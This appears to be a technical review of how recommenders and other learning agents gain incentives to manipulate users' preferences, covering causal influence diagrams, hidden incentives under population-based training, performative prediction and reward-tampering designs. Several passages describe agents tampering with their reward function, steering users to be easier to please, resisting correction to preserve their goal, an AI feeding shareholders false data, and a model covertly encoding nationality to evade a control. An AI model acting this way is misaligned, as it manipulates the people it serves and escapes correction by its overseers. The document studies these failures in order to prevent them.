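Three mechanism nodes matter for the frozen user model. They represent how users' opinions change in response to posts, how the predicted clicks depend on the posts and the model, and the recommender's policy. The policy depends on how clicks are predicted because it maximizes predicted clicks. The engineers' method determines whether the predictions depend on how users react. Kenton and colleagues point out that models are commonly trained on past user data. If users had reacted differently, those data would be different, and so would the predictions. In that case, there is a path from how users react, through how clicks are predicted, to the policy.

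When the model comes from pooled logs, the panda example passes the test for goal-directed influence, because the system's policy has adapted to the way posts change people. If panda posts had never made anyone fonder of pandas, each series would have produced about 1.65 showings and 0.66 clicks, the pooled rate would be 0.4, and the system would show cats. Because the posts do make users fonder of pandas, the rate is 0.77 and the system shows pandas.

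When each user in the data has seen only one post, the click rate for panda posts is 0.4 in both worlds, and the system shows cats in both. The test therefore finds no adaptation, which agrees with the original diagram.

The criterion can miss this, even though its proof holds for every possible set of functions, because the proof takes the scoring rule as given. To test for an arrow between two mechanism nodes, Kenton and colleagues likewise hold all other nodes fixed, change one of the two, and see whether the other responds. If the scoring rule is fixed, a change in how users react doesn't affect the policy, so no arrow directly connects users' reactions to the policy. The proof is correct for a system with that rule, but it doesn't cover how the engineers arrived at the rule.

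The two analyses can therefore give different answers about the same recommender and both be correct. Suppose one new user is immune to pandas. Her panda series still scores 2.44, so the system gains nothing from changing her opinions and by definition has no instrumental control incentive on them. But if everyone had been immune and the engineers had built the model from their clicks, the system would have chosen cats. Users are harmed just as much as when the reward is real clicks, so the second analysis is more useful here.

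### The intended reading

As Kenton and colleagues read it, the proposal fails if the model learns from ordinary logs. They add that Everitt and his coauthors "likely have in mind a different interpretation", in which another procedure derives the predictions from the model of the original user. The word "likely" is odd here, because Tom Everitt is an author of both papers. They refer to Farquhar and colleagues for the details. Under this second interpretation, the engineers learn the user's preferences, freeze them, and compute every predicted click as if those preferences still held, whatever she has seen since.

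The critique applies more to the diagram than to the paper as a whole. Everitt and colleagues state in the text next to the diagram that the predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts, and a model that meets this condition would give panda posts a rate of 0.4. But the diagram doesn't show this condition, so someone who applied the graphical criterion to the diagram alone would approve both models.

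Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis can be trusted only when no arrows lead into any mechanism node other than those of decisions. This means that the rules governing everything else must not depend on one another. The researchers consider this a reasonable assumption in many cases. For instance, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, because physics determines the relationship. A hand-written rule that gives a reward of 1 for each click is also independent of how users react.

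Recommenders are a hard case for this assumption. Kenton and colleagues warn that it is likely to fail for data that come from agents, such as sociological data or data that a reinforcement learning system generates during training. Click logs record how people responded to a system that was itself responding to people. Any score that engineers learn from these logs needs separate justification before anyone relies on the diagram.

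Taken literally, the condition may be stricter than this problem requires. A learned score has to depend on something about users to reflect what they like. It can depend on how people respond to a first post without endangering their preferences, as long as it doesn't depend on how posts change them.

### Limits of the adaptation test

Researchers can run the test directly in a simulation, where they write the rules for how users react. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed of political posts, for example, they could remove the rule that opposing views polarize users, retrain the system, and compare the two policies. The test remains mostly a thought experiment on a real platform because nobody can rewrite how its users react.

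It also depends on sorting variables into the right kinds. Ryan Carey, in a comment on the forum version of *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), wrote that the definition works well when the variables divide neatly into ordinary and mechanism nodes. A deployed recommender blurs that division, because a user's click is a single event, but once logged it also helps determine the rule that scores the next recommendation.

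The test can also flag a system that isn't manipulating users' preferences. So can Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a world of fixed preferences, which is nearly the same test. If an earlier recommender led most users to like jazz, a new system trained on their clicks will play jazz. Its policy depends on how users reacted to the earlier recommender, even though it only serves a taste they already have.

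Everitt and colleagues' condition separates the two cases better. If the system offered a current user a single jazz track, she would click on it about as often as the model predicts. If it offered her a single panda post, she would click with probability 0.4, well below the predicted 0.77. The gap is the part of the prediction that comes from changing her. Kenton and colleagues' test is more useful for ruling out that a policy was selected for its effect on users than for establishing that it was, since a policy that would be the same however users reacted can't have been selected for that effect.

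### Where the data would come from

The one-post method is the cleanest way to meet the condition, but it needs many users. Telling a click rate of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with reasonable confidence takes about 400 showings of each kind of post, which means 400 people if each person can supply only one showing. A company that sorts its posts into 50 topics and its users into 100 groups would need about two million people to test every topic on every group. A large platform could manage this, but 50 topics is a crude description of what people watch and read, and a finer one would need more people.

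A more basic difficulty is that one response reveals very little about the person who gave it. The diagram assumes that the system has a fairly accurate model of the user's original opinions. Her own click history is usually too short for that, so engineers combine it with the records of many other people, for example by assigning her to groups with similar interests. Some of those clicks were made before the recommender had changed the person clicking and some after, so it is hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones in the combined data. A company that wants a good model of each user therefore has an incentive to use this mixed data, which the proposal needs to avoid.

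Some platforms already collect data that could help. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) uses holdback data, which records what users do when the platform withholds a recommendation. The paper aims to avoid wasting scarce recommendation space on things users would have found anyway. It adapts an existing commercial model to use this data without any new system for collecting it. Training on data from both shown and withheld recommendations also made the model's click probabilities more accurate for users who did receive the recommendation. According to the paper, companies rarely use holdback data to build models of this kind.

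A frozen user model could use holdback data, which reflects less of the recommender's influence. This data can't replace the one-post data, though. If the platform withholds a panda post from a user, her behavior shows what she does without it but gives no direct evidence of whether she would have clicked on it. She may also have used the platform for years before it withheld anything. In that case, earlier recommenders have already shaped her "original" opinions, and freezing them protects her only from later changes.

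### Updating the model without restoring the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that there is no settled way to keep a frozen model up to date. One option is to refreeze it at intervals so that each version reflects the user's current tastes. Whether this brings back the incentive to change those tastes depends on how far ahead the system plans.

Suppose the engineers measure the cat and panda user's opinions perfectly every night and a liking for pandas lasts. If the system counts only the current day's score, it compares 0.97 for cats with 0.66 for pandas and shows her cats. If she comes to like pandas through a friend, that night's update will reflect the change and the system will show her pandas the next day. This handles the case that worried Kasirzadeh and Evans.

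Now suppose the system adds up its scores over two days. Showing cats on both days scores 1.94. Showing pandas on the first day scores only 0.66, but there is a 0.4 chance that she clicks on one and becomes a panda lover. If she does, the updated model gives the next day's panda series a score of 5. Otherwise the system shows cats the next day and scores 0.97. The expected total is 0.66 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.97, or about 3.24, so the system again has an incentive to change her preferences.

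An accurate update is therefore safe only if the system ignores scores that come after it. The engineers would have to make the system myopic from one update to the next, but Krueger and his coauthors found that training can undermine myopia even when the discount factor is zero.

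## Training for accurate prediction alone

A news recommender trained only to predict clicks can gain accuracy by making its users easier to predict instead of forecasting better. It can narrow what each person wants or drive away the people it predicts badly.

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learning system's input data that the system itself causes. A recommender can change the mix of people who visit (covariate shift) or what the same people click on (concept shift). Both can raise accuracy, but only concept shift involves users' preferences.

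A prediction that affects its own accuracy is not bad in itself. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake when they hear it, but this serves its designers' goal of reducing collisions. The news recommender's designers wanted better predictions about the readers they had, so Krueger and his coauthors regard replacing those readers with more predictable ones as a form of cheating.

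A live platform learns from the people it serves, so its recommendations can affect the data it later has to predict. This violates the usual assumption in prediction theory that every data point comes independently from one unchanging distribution. If that assumption held, the system could not make its predictions more accurate by changing users' preferences.

### Incentives that a learner may not act on

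Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed, or pursued. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

For example, suppose a news site can predict its retired readers well and its student readers badly. Driving the students away would make its predictions more accurate overall, so there is an incentive to do it. This incentive stays hidden from a learner that responds only to its error on the current visit. Even if the incentive is revealed, a learner might not pursue it, because working out which articles repel students could be too hard or another way of improving accuracy could work better.

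Engineers already rely on keeping some incentives hidden from models. A model would score better if it memorized the answers in its test set, so engineers keep the test set out of its training data. The incentive remains, but the model has no way to learn to act on it.

Causal influence diagrams show whether an incentive can be present, but not whether a particular algorithm will find it. Experiments on realistic systems are hard to interpret because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or lack of capacity. Krueger and his coauthors therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that they expected any learner to pursue the incentive if it was revealed.

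### A prediction task with a way to cheat

In the first test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. They come from these distributions:

y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²)  and  y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

N(0, v) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and s is a hidden state equal to 0 or 1. If the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, s is 0 on the next step; otherwise, it is 1. The learner's loss is its squared error.

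Both numbers average 0 in every state, so the best prediction for the current step is always 0 for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for y₂ sets the next y₁ to exactly 0, which makes that y₁ perfectly predictable.

When σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. If it instead predicts slightly more than 0.5 for y₂, its error on y₂ rises to about 1.25, but its error on y₁ falls to zero. The worse prediction of y₂ therefore lowers the total error to about 1.25 in the long run.

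Gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't find this strategy. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, which on average moves the prediction for y₂ toward 0. The strategy's benefit comes one step later, as a lower error on y₁, and gradient descent doesn't trace that improvement back to the earlier prediction. Learners trained this way passed the test.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

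The second test uses reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its previous one:

R = I(previous choice was to cooperate) − ½·I(current choice is to cooperate) − ½

Here I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The possible rewards are:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
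|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. An agent with a discount factor above 0.5 should therefore cooperate, but a myopic agent should defect. Defecting passes the test, because cooperating represents giving something up now to get an easier environment later, as a recommender might do by changing its users' preferences.

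Each agent can't observe its previous choice, and its policy is a single probability of defecting. The researchers trained the agents with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when reward follows it, and the agents learned to defect.

### What happens when training selects whole learners

The researchers then added population-based training, a method that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. It works as follows:

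1. Many learners train side by side for T steps, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. The method scores each learner. In the unit tests, the score was the learner's performance on the last of the T steps.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned as well as their settings.
4. It changes every learner's settings slightly at random, and the cycle starts again.

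This creates two levels of learning, an inner loop that trains each learner as usual and an outer loop that selects among them. The inner loop was as myopic as before and the rewards were the same, yet many populations now failed both tests. They failed more often when T was short, which gives selection more chances to act, and when the population was large, which makes it more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner to copy.

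The two loops assign credit differently. REINFORCE credits each action with the reward that immediately follows it, so it favors defecting. Selection compares learners' scores regardless of which actions earned them, and a learner's score depends partly on the situation its earlier actions created. A habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −½, so selection copies the cooperator, even though defecting would have given the cooperator a higher immediate reward at every step.

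Populations also failed with T equal to 1, when selection acts after every step and uses only the latest reward, so the outer loop's longer timescale does not fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues give an example of five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores ½, because it cooperated on the step before, so the method copies it over one of the others. On the next step the copy scores ½ for the same reason, but the original defector now scores −½. Their example stops about there, but if the same rules continue, both defectors soon score −½ while the cooperators still score 0, and within a few rounds cooperators replace them both.

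The outer loop can therefore also work through correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperating correlates with higher rewards even though it doesn't raise the current reward.

The researchers tested the two explanations separately. To isolate the longer timescale, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the sum of the last T rewards. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1. To isolate correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning.

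### How Q-learning can fail without an outer loop

With a discount factor of zero, Q-learning estimates the average immediate reward for each action. In this experiment the agent chose at random on 10% of steps. If its previous choice were equally likely to be either action, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and it would defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so it mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −½, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. This can make the two estimates roughly equal.

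In 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. This balance can sustain itself because whenever defecting has the higher estimate, the agent defects several times in a row, receives −½ for most of those choices, and so lowers the estimate again. In the other runs it settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though the researchers haven't proved that they last forever.

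These failures occurred only when the researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of having earned −½ by defecting after a defection, and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without these conditions, the agent always learned to defect. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a zero discount factor guarantees myopic behavior, but it provides little evidence about how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

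This test is also relevant to Carey's Q-learning example. In that example, if the agent is just the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, influence on the next state is only a side effect. In this test, that side effect changes the data used to make the estimates, which changes the action the agent picks.

### A simulated news site

To see what this could mean for recommendation, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, g, and a list of interests, W, with one number for each type of article. Every step runs as follows:

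1. A user arrives. More loyal types are more likely to appear, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of g.
2. The recommender, which knows the user's type, predicts how likely the user is to choose each type of article. It picks the top article at random according to those probabilities.
3. The user clicks on an article, with probabilities that depend on W in the same way. The recommender learns from the result.
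4. The loyalty of that user type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales all of its interests so that their squares add up to 1, which means that a gain for one topic is a loss for the others.

Suppose a user type has an interest of 0.316 in every topic. After its users have seen ten sports articles in the top position, its interest in sports rises to about 0.34 and its interest in each other topic falls to about 0.31. Its loyalty rises by about 0.1, which makes it roughly 10% more likely to appear relative to the other types.

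The loyalty rule represents self-selection, in which people return to sites that suit them. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe something they have seen before. The researchers call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". The published equations also seem incomplete, because with interests scaled this way, no article could have a click probability above about 24%, yet the reported accuracies exceed 60%.

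The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict which article the user would choose. Twenty of these networks ran at once, each with its own copy of the users. In 20 trials, population-based training replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps. In another 20 trials with matching random seeds, the networks kept learning without being replaced.

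They measured the change in interests by the cosine distance between each user type's original and current interests, which is zero if the balance among topics hasn't changed. They measured the change in the mix of users by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With selection, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

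The simulation always raises users' interest in the top article, so any recommender causes some drift. The experiment tests whether selection adds to this drift because drift improves accuracy. A more accurate recommender might cause more drift anyway, by showing people more of what they already like and so keeping them loyal. Krueger and his coauthors therefore also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. The networks under selection caused less drift than the others when accuracy was below 60% and more when it was above 60%. The researchers infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

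This comparison is more informative than the difference in speed, but it is confounded because drift itself raises accuracy by making users easier to predict. A more direct approach would be the adaptation test of Kenton and his coauthors, which would involve training one population of networks on users who can change and another on users who can't, then running both on identical users to see which changes them more.

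The results held under other simulation settings as long as the user types began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers suspect that interests have to change slowly for selection to exploit them, because a change in interests forces the network to revise its predictions.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner gives something up to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. When there are more learners than steps between selections, the method scores each learner before it can return to a copy it has changed.

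In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator now loses half a point and gives its successor a full point. Population-based training compares learners, so helping a rival reduces the cooperator's chance of being copied. In both unit tests, swapping brought undesirable behavior close to its level without selection, and none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. The main exceptions were small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and T equal to 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

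On the simulated news site, swapping made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training. It mainly slowed the learning of networks that weren't under selection. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site diverge. They all start with the same users, but one copy's users may come to prefer sports and another's politics. A network that has adapted to one group then predicts the next group badly. In the unit tests, by contrast, every copy follows the same simple rules and has the same best behavior.

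A real platform could imitate context swapping by moving each model to a new group of users before measuring it. The groups would have to be similar and have little influence on one another. That is hard to arrange on a social network, where users in different groups read each other's posts.

### Retraining and steering

The same feedback has a mathematical theory. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Its expected loss, which they call the performative risk, is

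PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss on it. The parameters matter twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data.

Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, deploy it and start again. Each round treats the data as fixed. If the process converges, it reaches a performatively stable point, a model that is the best fit for the data it produces. A performatively optimal model, which is generally a different one, has the lowest possible performative risk, meaning the lowest expected loss on the data that result from deploying it.

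Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the example works equally well with clicks. Let X be 1 for sports fans and −1 for everyone else. The model predicts that a user will click on a sports article with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. μ is how far each group's click rate would be from 50% without any influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects behavior. The loss is the squared error. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

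Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. If a model starts by predicting 50% for everyone, fans click 70% of the time. After retraining, the model predicts 70%, which raises the true rate to 74%. Further retraining brings the prediction and the true rate to a stable point at 75%. The optimal model instead predicts 83.3%, and fans click 76.7% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point, because the exaggerated prediction pushes fans toward clicking and makes their behavior less uncertain.

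Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split this kind of improvement into learning, which is predicting the current data better, and steering, which is moving the data to where prediction is easier. These correspond to Krueger and his coauthors' two ways of becoming more accurate. In the example, going from the stable point to the optimum increases the loss on the current data by 0.0069, but steering reduces the loss by 0.0111.

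This helps to explain the unit tests. Gradient descent resembles retraining because it treats the current data as given. Selecting among whole learners means comparing them on data that each has helped to produce, so it can reward steering.

Retraining can still change people. It raised the fans' click rate from 70% to 75%, though no step in the process selected a model for having that effect. In this report's terms, this is drift without tampering. A stable point may also be undesirable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data the model collects never contradict it. Perdomo and his coauthors proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, but that it can fail to converge if any of their assumptions doesn't hold.

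The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. That assumption doesn't fit users whose tastes build up over time. On the simulated news site, for example, the same network would face different users after a hundred steps than after ten.

There may be several stable points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money partly in response. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Under the paper's formula, repeated retraining leads to 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and to 90% if it is above, without any comparison of which stable point would be easiest to predict.

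A forecaster that maximizes its expected score takes into account how its forecast will affect the outcome. Even a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts when they can't affect events, then generally favors an inaccurate forecast. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructed a simple class of rules that discourages such manipulation when there are only two outcomes. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily accurate for every way the world might respond. This limit applies to a recommender that predicts which of ten articles a user will choose. Changing the scoring rule is therefore less promising than controlling whether training can optimize over the recommender's effect on users.

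### Outer loops in current systems

In *MONA*, a paper on myopic training, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models to maximize only the reward for their current step, relying on an overseer's judgment of that step for foresight. They describe Everitt and his coauthors' recommender as a special case of this method with no environment reward. They also use the same kind of causal influence diagram to show that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

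In one of their experiments, a model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers made nationality perfectly predict the correct decision, so conveying it in the rewrite would increase the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to do this by describing the same finances more or less favorably depending on nationality, but myopic training did not. When the researchers scored each rewrite by whether a frozen model made the correct decision from it, the score again depended on the outcome, and the myopically trained model learned to encode nationality in the rewrite's tone.

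Live experiments can also bring the outcomes of recommendations back into a recommender's development. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language models do much of the work of improving the ranking model. An inner loop trains the ranking model on logged data. In an outer loop, language models propose changes to its training method, its architecture and the definition of its reward. The system tests the most promising versions on live users, and the results, which can take days or weeks to arrive, help determine which versions continue. In one case, the system tuned four settings of the reward using live results alone, which raised the main metric for the relevant part of YouTube by 0.21%.

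This inner loop estimates the long-term value of a ranking, so it isn't a pure click predictor, but the same outer loop could be used with a myopic predictor. If a version changes its users in a way that improves the live metrics, and the same users stay with it throughout the experiment, the outer loop will favor that version, whatever discount factor the inner loop uses.

Population-based training has more control over behavior because it copies learned parameters directly, while the YouTube system selects designs and retrains them. Engineers also review the YouTube system's live results. Companies have long chosen between recommenders by comparing them on live users, so people were running an outer loop before language models took over part of it. Automation mostly lets the loop test more candidates and select more often. Wang and colleagues report on the order of 100 experiments a week,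 compared with between one and ten for engineers. In the unit tests, more candidates and more frequent selection both made failures more common.

Similar systems are spreading, and *RecHarness* (2026) lists several. *AgentX* (2026) describes one at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that turned 374 ideas into ten launchable changes in three weeks and increased the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. It evaluates ideas through live experiments, and safeguards can block a change. Neither the YouTube nor the Kuaishou paper reports a test for hidden incentives, so the gains could come from better recommendations, from changes in users, or from both. Short experiments limit what such a system can exploit, because a change in users that improves the metrics only after the experiment ends can't affect which version wins.

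## Taking the reward from the user's own preferences

A recommender can also take its reward from the user. She might rate its suggestions, choose between two of them, or correct its mistakes about what she wants. Clicks are then only evidence of her preferences, and she can say so if she regrets clicking on a post. But she gives her ratings after the system has acted, so posts that change her preferences can also change her ratings.

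### The reward function the system has and the one the user wants

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study agents whose reward function can change while they run. They distinguish the implemented reward function, which scores the agent, from the intended reward function, which the user wants the agent to follow. In a recommender, the implemented function might be a program that estimates from a user's ratings how much she values each post. It matches the intended function only if those estimates are right.

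The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the implemented reward function at first rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares hold the reward for a rock and the reward for a diamond, and stepping on either one switches its value between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both values to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds, which earns it more reward than collecting diamonds alone.

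Everitt and his coauthors call this reward function tampering. Users who correct an agent need some way to change its reward function, and the agent may be able to use the same method.

### Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

One remedy is for the agent to evaluate future states with its current reward function. Let Fₜ be the reward function implemented at step t, and Sₜ the state of the world at that step. An ordinary agent at step 1 maximizes F₂(S₂) + F₃(S₃) + …, so it can gain by altering F₂ and F₃. An agent that uses its current function maximizes F₁(S₂) + F₁(S₃) + … instead, and altering the later functions doesn't directly change that sum.

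But at step 2 the agent will act on F₂, whatever that turns out to be. It may spend the morning moving rocks into the goal area and the afternoon taking them out again. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this time inconsistency, which they abbreviate to TI:

- A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later choices will follow a different function. It therefore has an incentive to keep its present one. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.
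- A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would follow its present function to the end. It has no reason to cause or prevent a change. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the reward squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

The result for TI-ignoring agents assumes that the implemented function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does, and that it scores only the state of the world. The result for TI-considering agents also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world works, since otherwise an agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts.

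In principle, direct learning needs no implemented function. The agent tries to maximize the intended function, which it doesn't know, and treats everything the user tells it as evidence. In the diagram, each path from the user's feedback to the reward runs through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, it therefore goes straight to the user. This incentive is mostly welcome, though Everitt and colleagues note that it could also lead an agent to interrogate people by force. The design depends on the designer's account of how a person with given preferences would respond. That account usually assumes that people act more or less rationally, which doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted.

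The last design uses a counterfactual reward function, which is what the implemented function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the function to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. However, the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

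All of these results assume what the paper calls a "fixed, intended task". The user in the grid wants diamonds throughout. Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that a recommender's user is different, because her preferences determine the correct reward and recommendations change those preferences. Their objection is right, but it affects some of the designs much more than others.

### What happens when the user can change

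An informal analysis posted online examines the designs after one change to the model, which lets the intended function differ from step to step depending on its previous value, the state of the world and the agent's action. The implemented function follows the intended one, since people correct a system according to what they currently want. For each design, the analysis checks whether the diagram now contains a path from the agent's action, through the user's later preferences, to the reward.

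The example of the cat and panda user illustrates the differences. The system again plans for two days and learns her tastes perfectly each night. A day of cats scores 0.97 by her original tastes and a day of pandas scores 0.66, but a day of pandas has a 0.4 chance of turning her into a panda lover.

Under direct learning, each day's reward depends on what she wants that day, so the system starts with pandas, just as it did with a nightly updated user model. It hasn't misread or deceived her. Direct learning solved the original problem because the agent could not affect the intended function. Once the agent can affect it, the agent can gain by making her easier to please.

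The TI-considering design has the opposite fault, an incentive to stop the user's preferences from changing. Suppose a friend will persuade the user tonight to prefer pandas. The system could prevent this by replacing one cat post with a post about how dull pandas are, which would lower today's score by 0.1. If it does nothing, tomorrow's recommender will show pandas, which today's function scores at 0.66, for a total of 0.97 + 0.66 = 1.63. If it shows the post, the user keeps her old tastes and the total is 0.87 + 0.97 = 1.84, so it shows the post. The online analysis has a less trivial example, in which an AI runs a company for profit and the shareholders may come to care about the company's emissions. The AI could protect its current goal by giving the shareholders false data.

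A TI-ignoring system plans as though tomorrow's recommender will also use today's tastes. It expects 1.94 from two days of cats, 1.84 if it includes the post about dull pandas, and 1.63 if it starts with a day of pandas. It therefore shows cats and doesn't try to change her tastes. If her friend persuades her to prefer pandas, it adopts her new tastes overnight and shows pandas in the morning. This handles the problem of updating a frozen user model better than making the system myopic, because the system can still count later days, as long as it scores them by her present preferences.

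The online analysis reaches the same result from its diagram, but its closing section includes a warning that a TI-ignoring agent would try to preserve people's beliefs. The diagram doesn't support that warning, because no path leads from the user's later preferences to a TI-ignoring agent's reward. That agent gains nothing by keeping the preferences fixed or by changing them. The incentive to preserve beliefs belongs to the TI-considering agent.

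This verdict assumes that the user's preferences do not affect the state of the world, since the modified diagram has no arrow from one to the other. Real users act on their preferences, for instance by clicking, and a recommender's state usually includes those clicks. If the current reward function gives a point per click, today's posts can affect the user's later tastes, which affect her clicks and therefore the reward. A TI-ignoring agent with that function is an ordinary click maximizer. To be safe, the function has to score the posts themselves by her present tastes, as a frozen user model does, and leave out how she responds to them.

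A counterfactual reward function uses the preferences the user would have had under a harmless policy, so the system can't affect them. It can still gain from making the user's actual feedback more informative about those preferences. This approach is difficult in practice because someone has to choose the harmless policy and predict how the user's tastes would have developed under it, which requires a good model of how people change. For a recommender, a chronological feed is an obvious candidate for the harmless policy, but it also influences people.

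Designers could fix direct learning by having the system learn and serve the preferences the user started with, though those may not be the right ones to serve. Her later preferences would then affect the reward only through what the system learns from her. The system might still discourage her from changing, because her ratings would stop revealing her original preferences if she did, but only while it had more to learn about them.

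| Design | Incentive if the user's preferences are fixed | Path through her preferences if they can change | What the system could gain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Tamper with the reward function | Yes | Making her easier to please |
| Current function, TI-considering | Preserve the reward function | Yes, through the later recommender's choices | Keeping her from changing her mind |
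| Current function, TI-ignoring | None | No | Nothing |
| Direct learning of her preferences at each step | Make feedback more informative | Yes | Making her easier to please |
| Direct learning of her original preferences | Make feedback more informative | Only through what the system learns | Keeping her feedback informative |
| Counterfactual reward function | Make feedback more informative | Only through what the system learns | Keeping her feedback informative |

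The verdicts in the last two rows, and the one for TI-ignoring agents, assume that the reward doesn't depend on her responses in any other way.

An incentive to keep feedback informative is also weak protection against manipulation when several systems interact with the same people. The forum post *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers two people who each have an assistant. One assistant might manipulate the other person to change what the other assistant learns. The post proposes that assistants assume all people have similar values, so that each can learn about its own user by watching the other person's honest choices. A commenter replied that this would work only temporarily, because an assistant that has learned what it needs can start manipulating.

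### Learning processes that an agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general test for such designs. They treat a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function R once the agent has a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from facts about the environment:

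P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here the sum runs over all possible environments μ. The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines the right reward function. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either career. The child still asks her, for a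 total of 9 instead of 1, even though that choice scores worse under both reward functions.

The process can also be unriggable but influenceable. If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the answer.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid where each move reduced the score by 0.1 and the agent could walk to a pile of money or a stethoscope. They counted the mother's answer as correct. When the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking either. Its reward function stayed half banker and half doctor, so it took the money, which gave an apparent score of 4.9 but a true score of −0.1. A version with a counterfactual reward function went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the answers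 were random and independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he stood closer. Its average score appeared to be 5.2 but was really 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual version.

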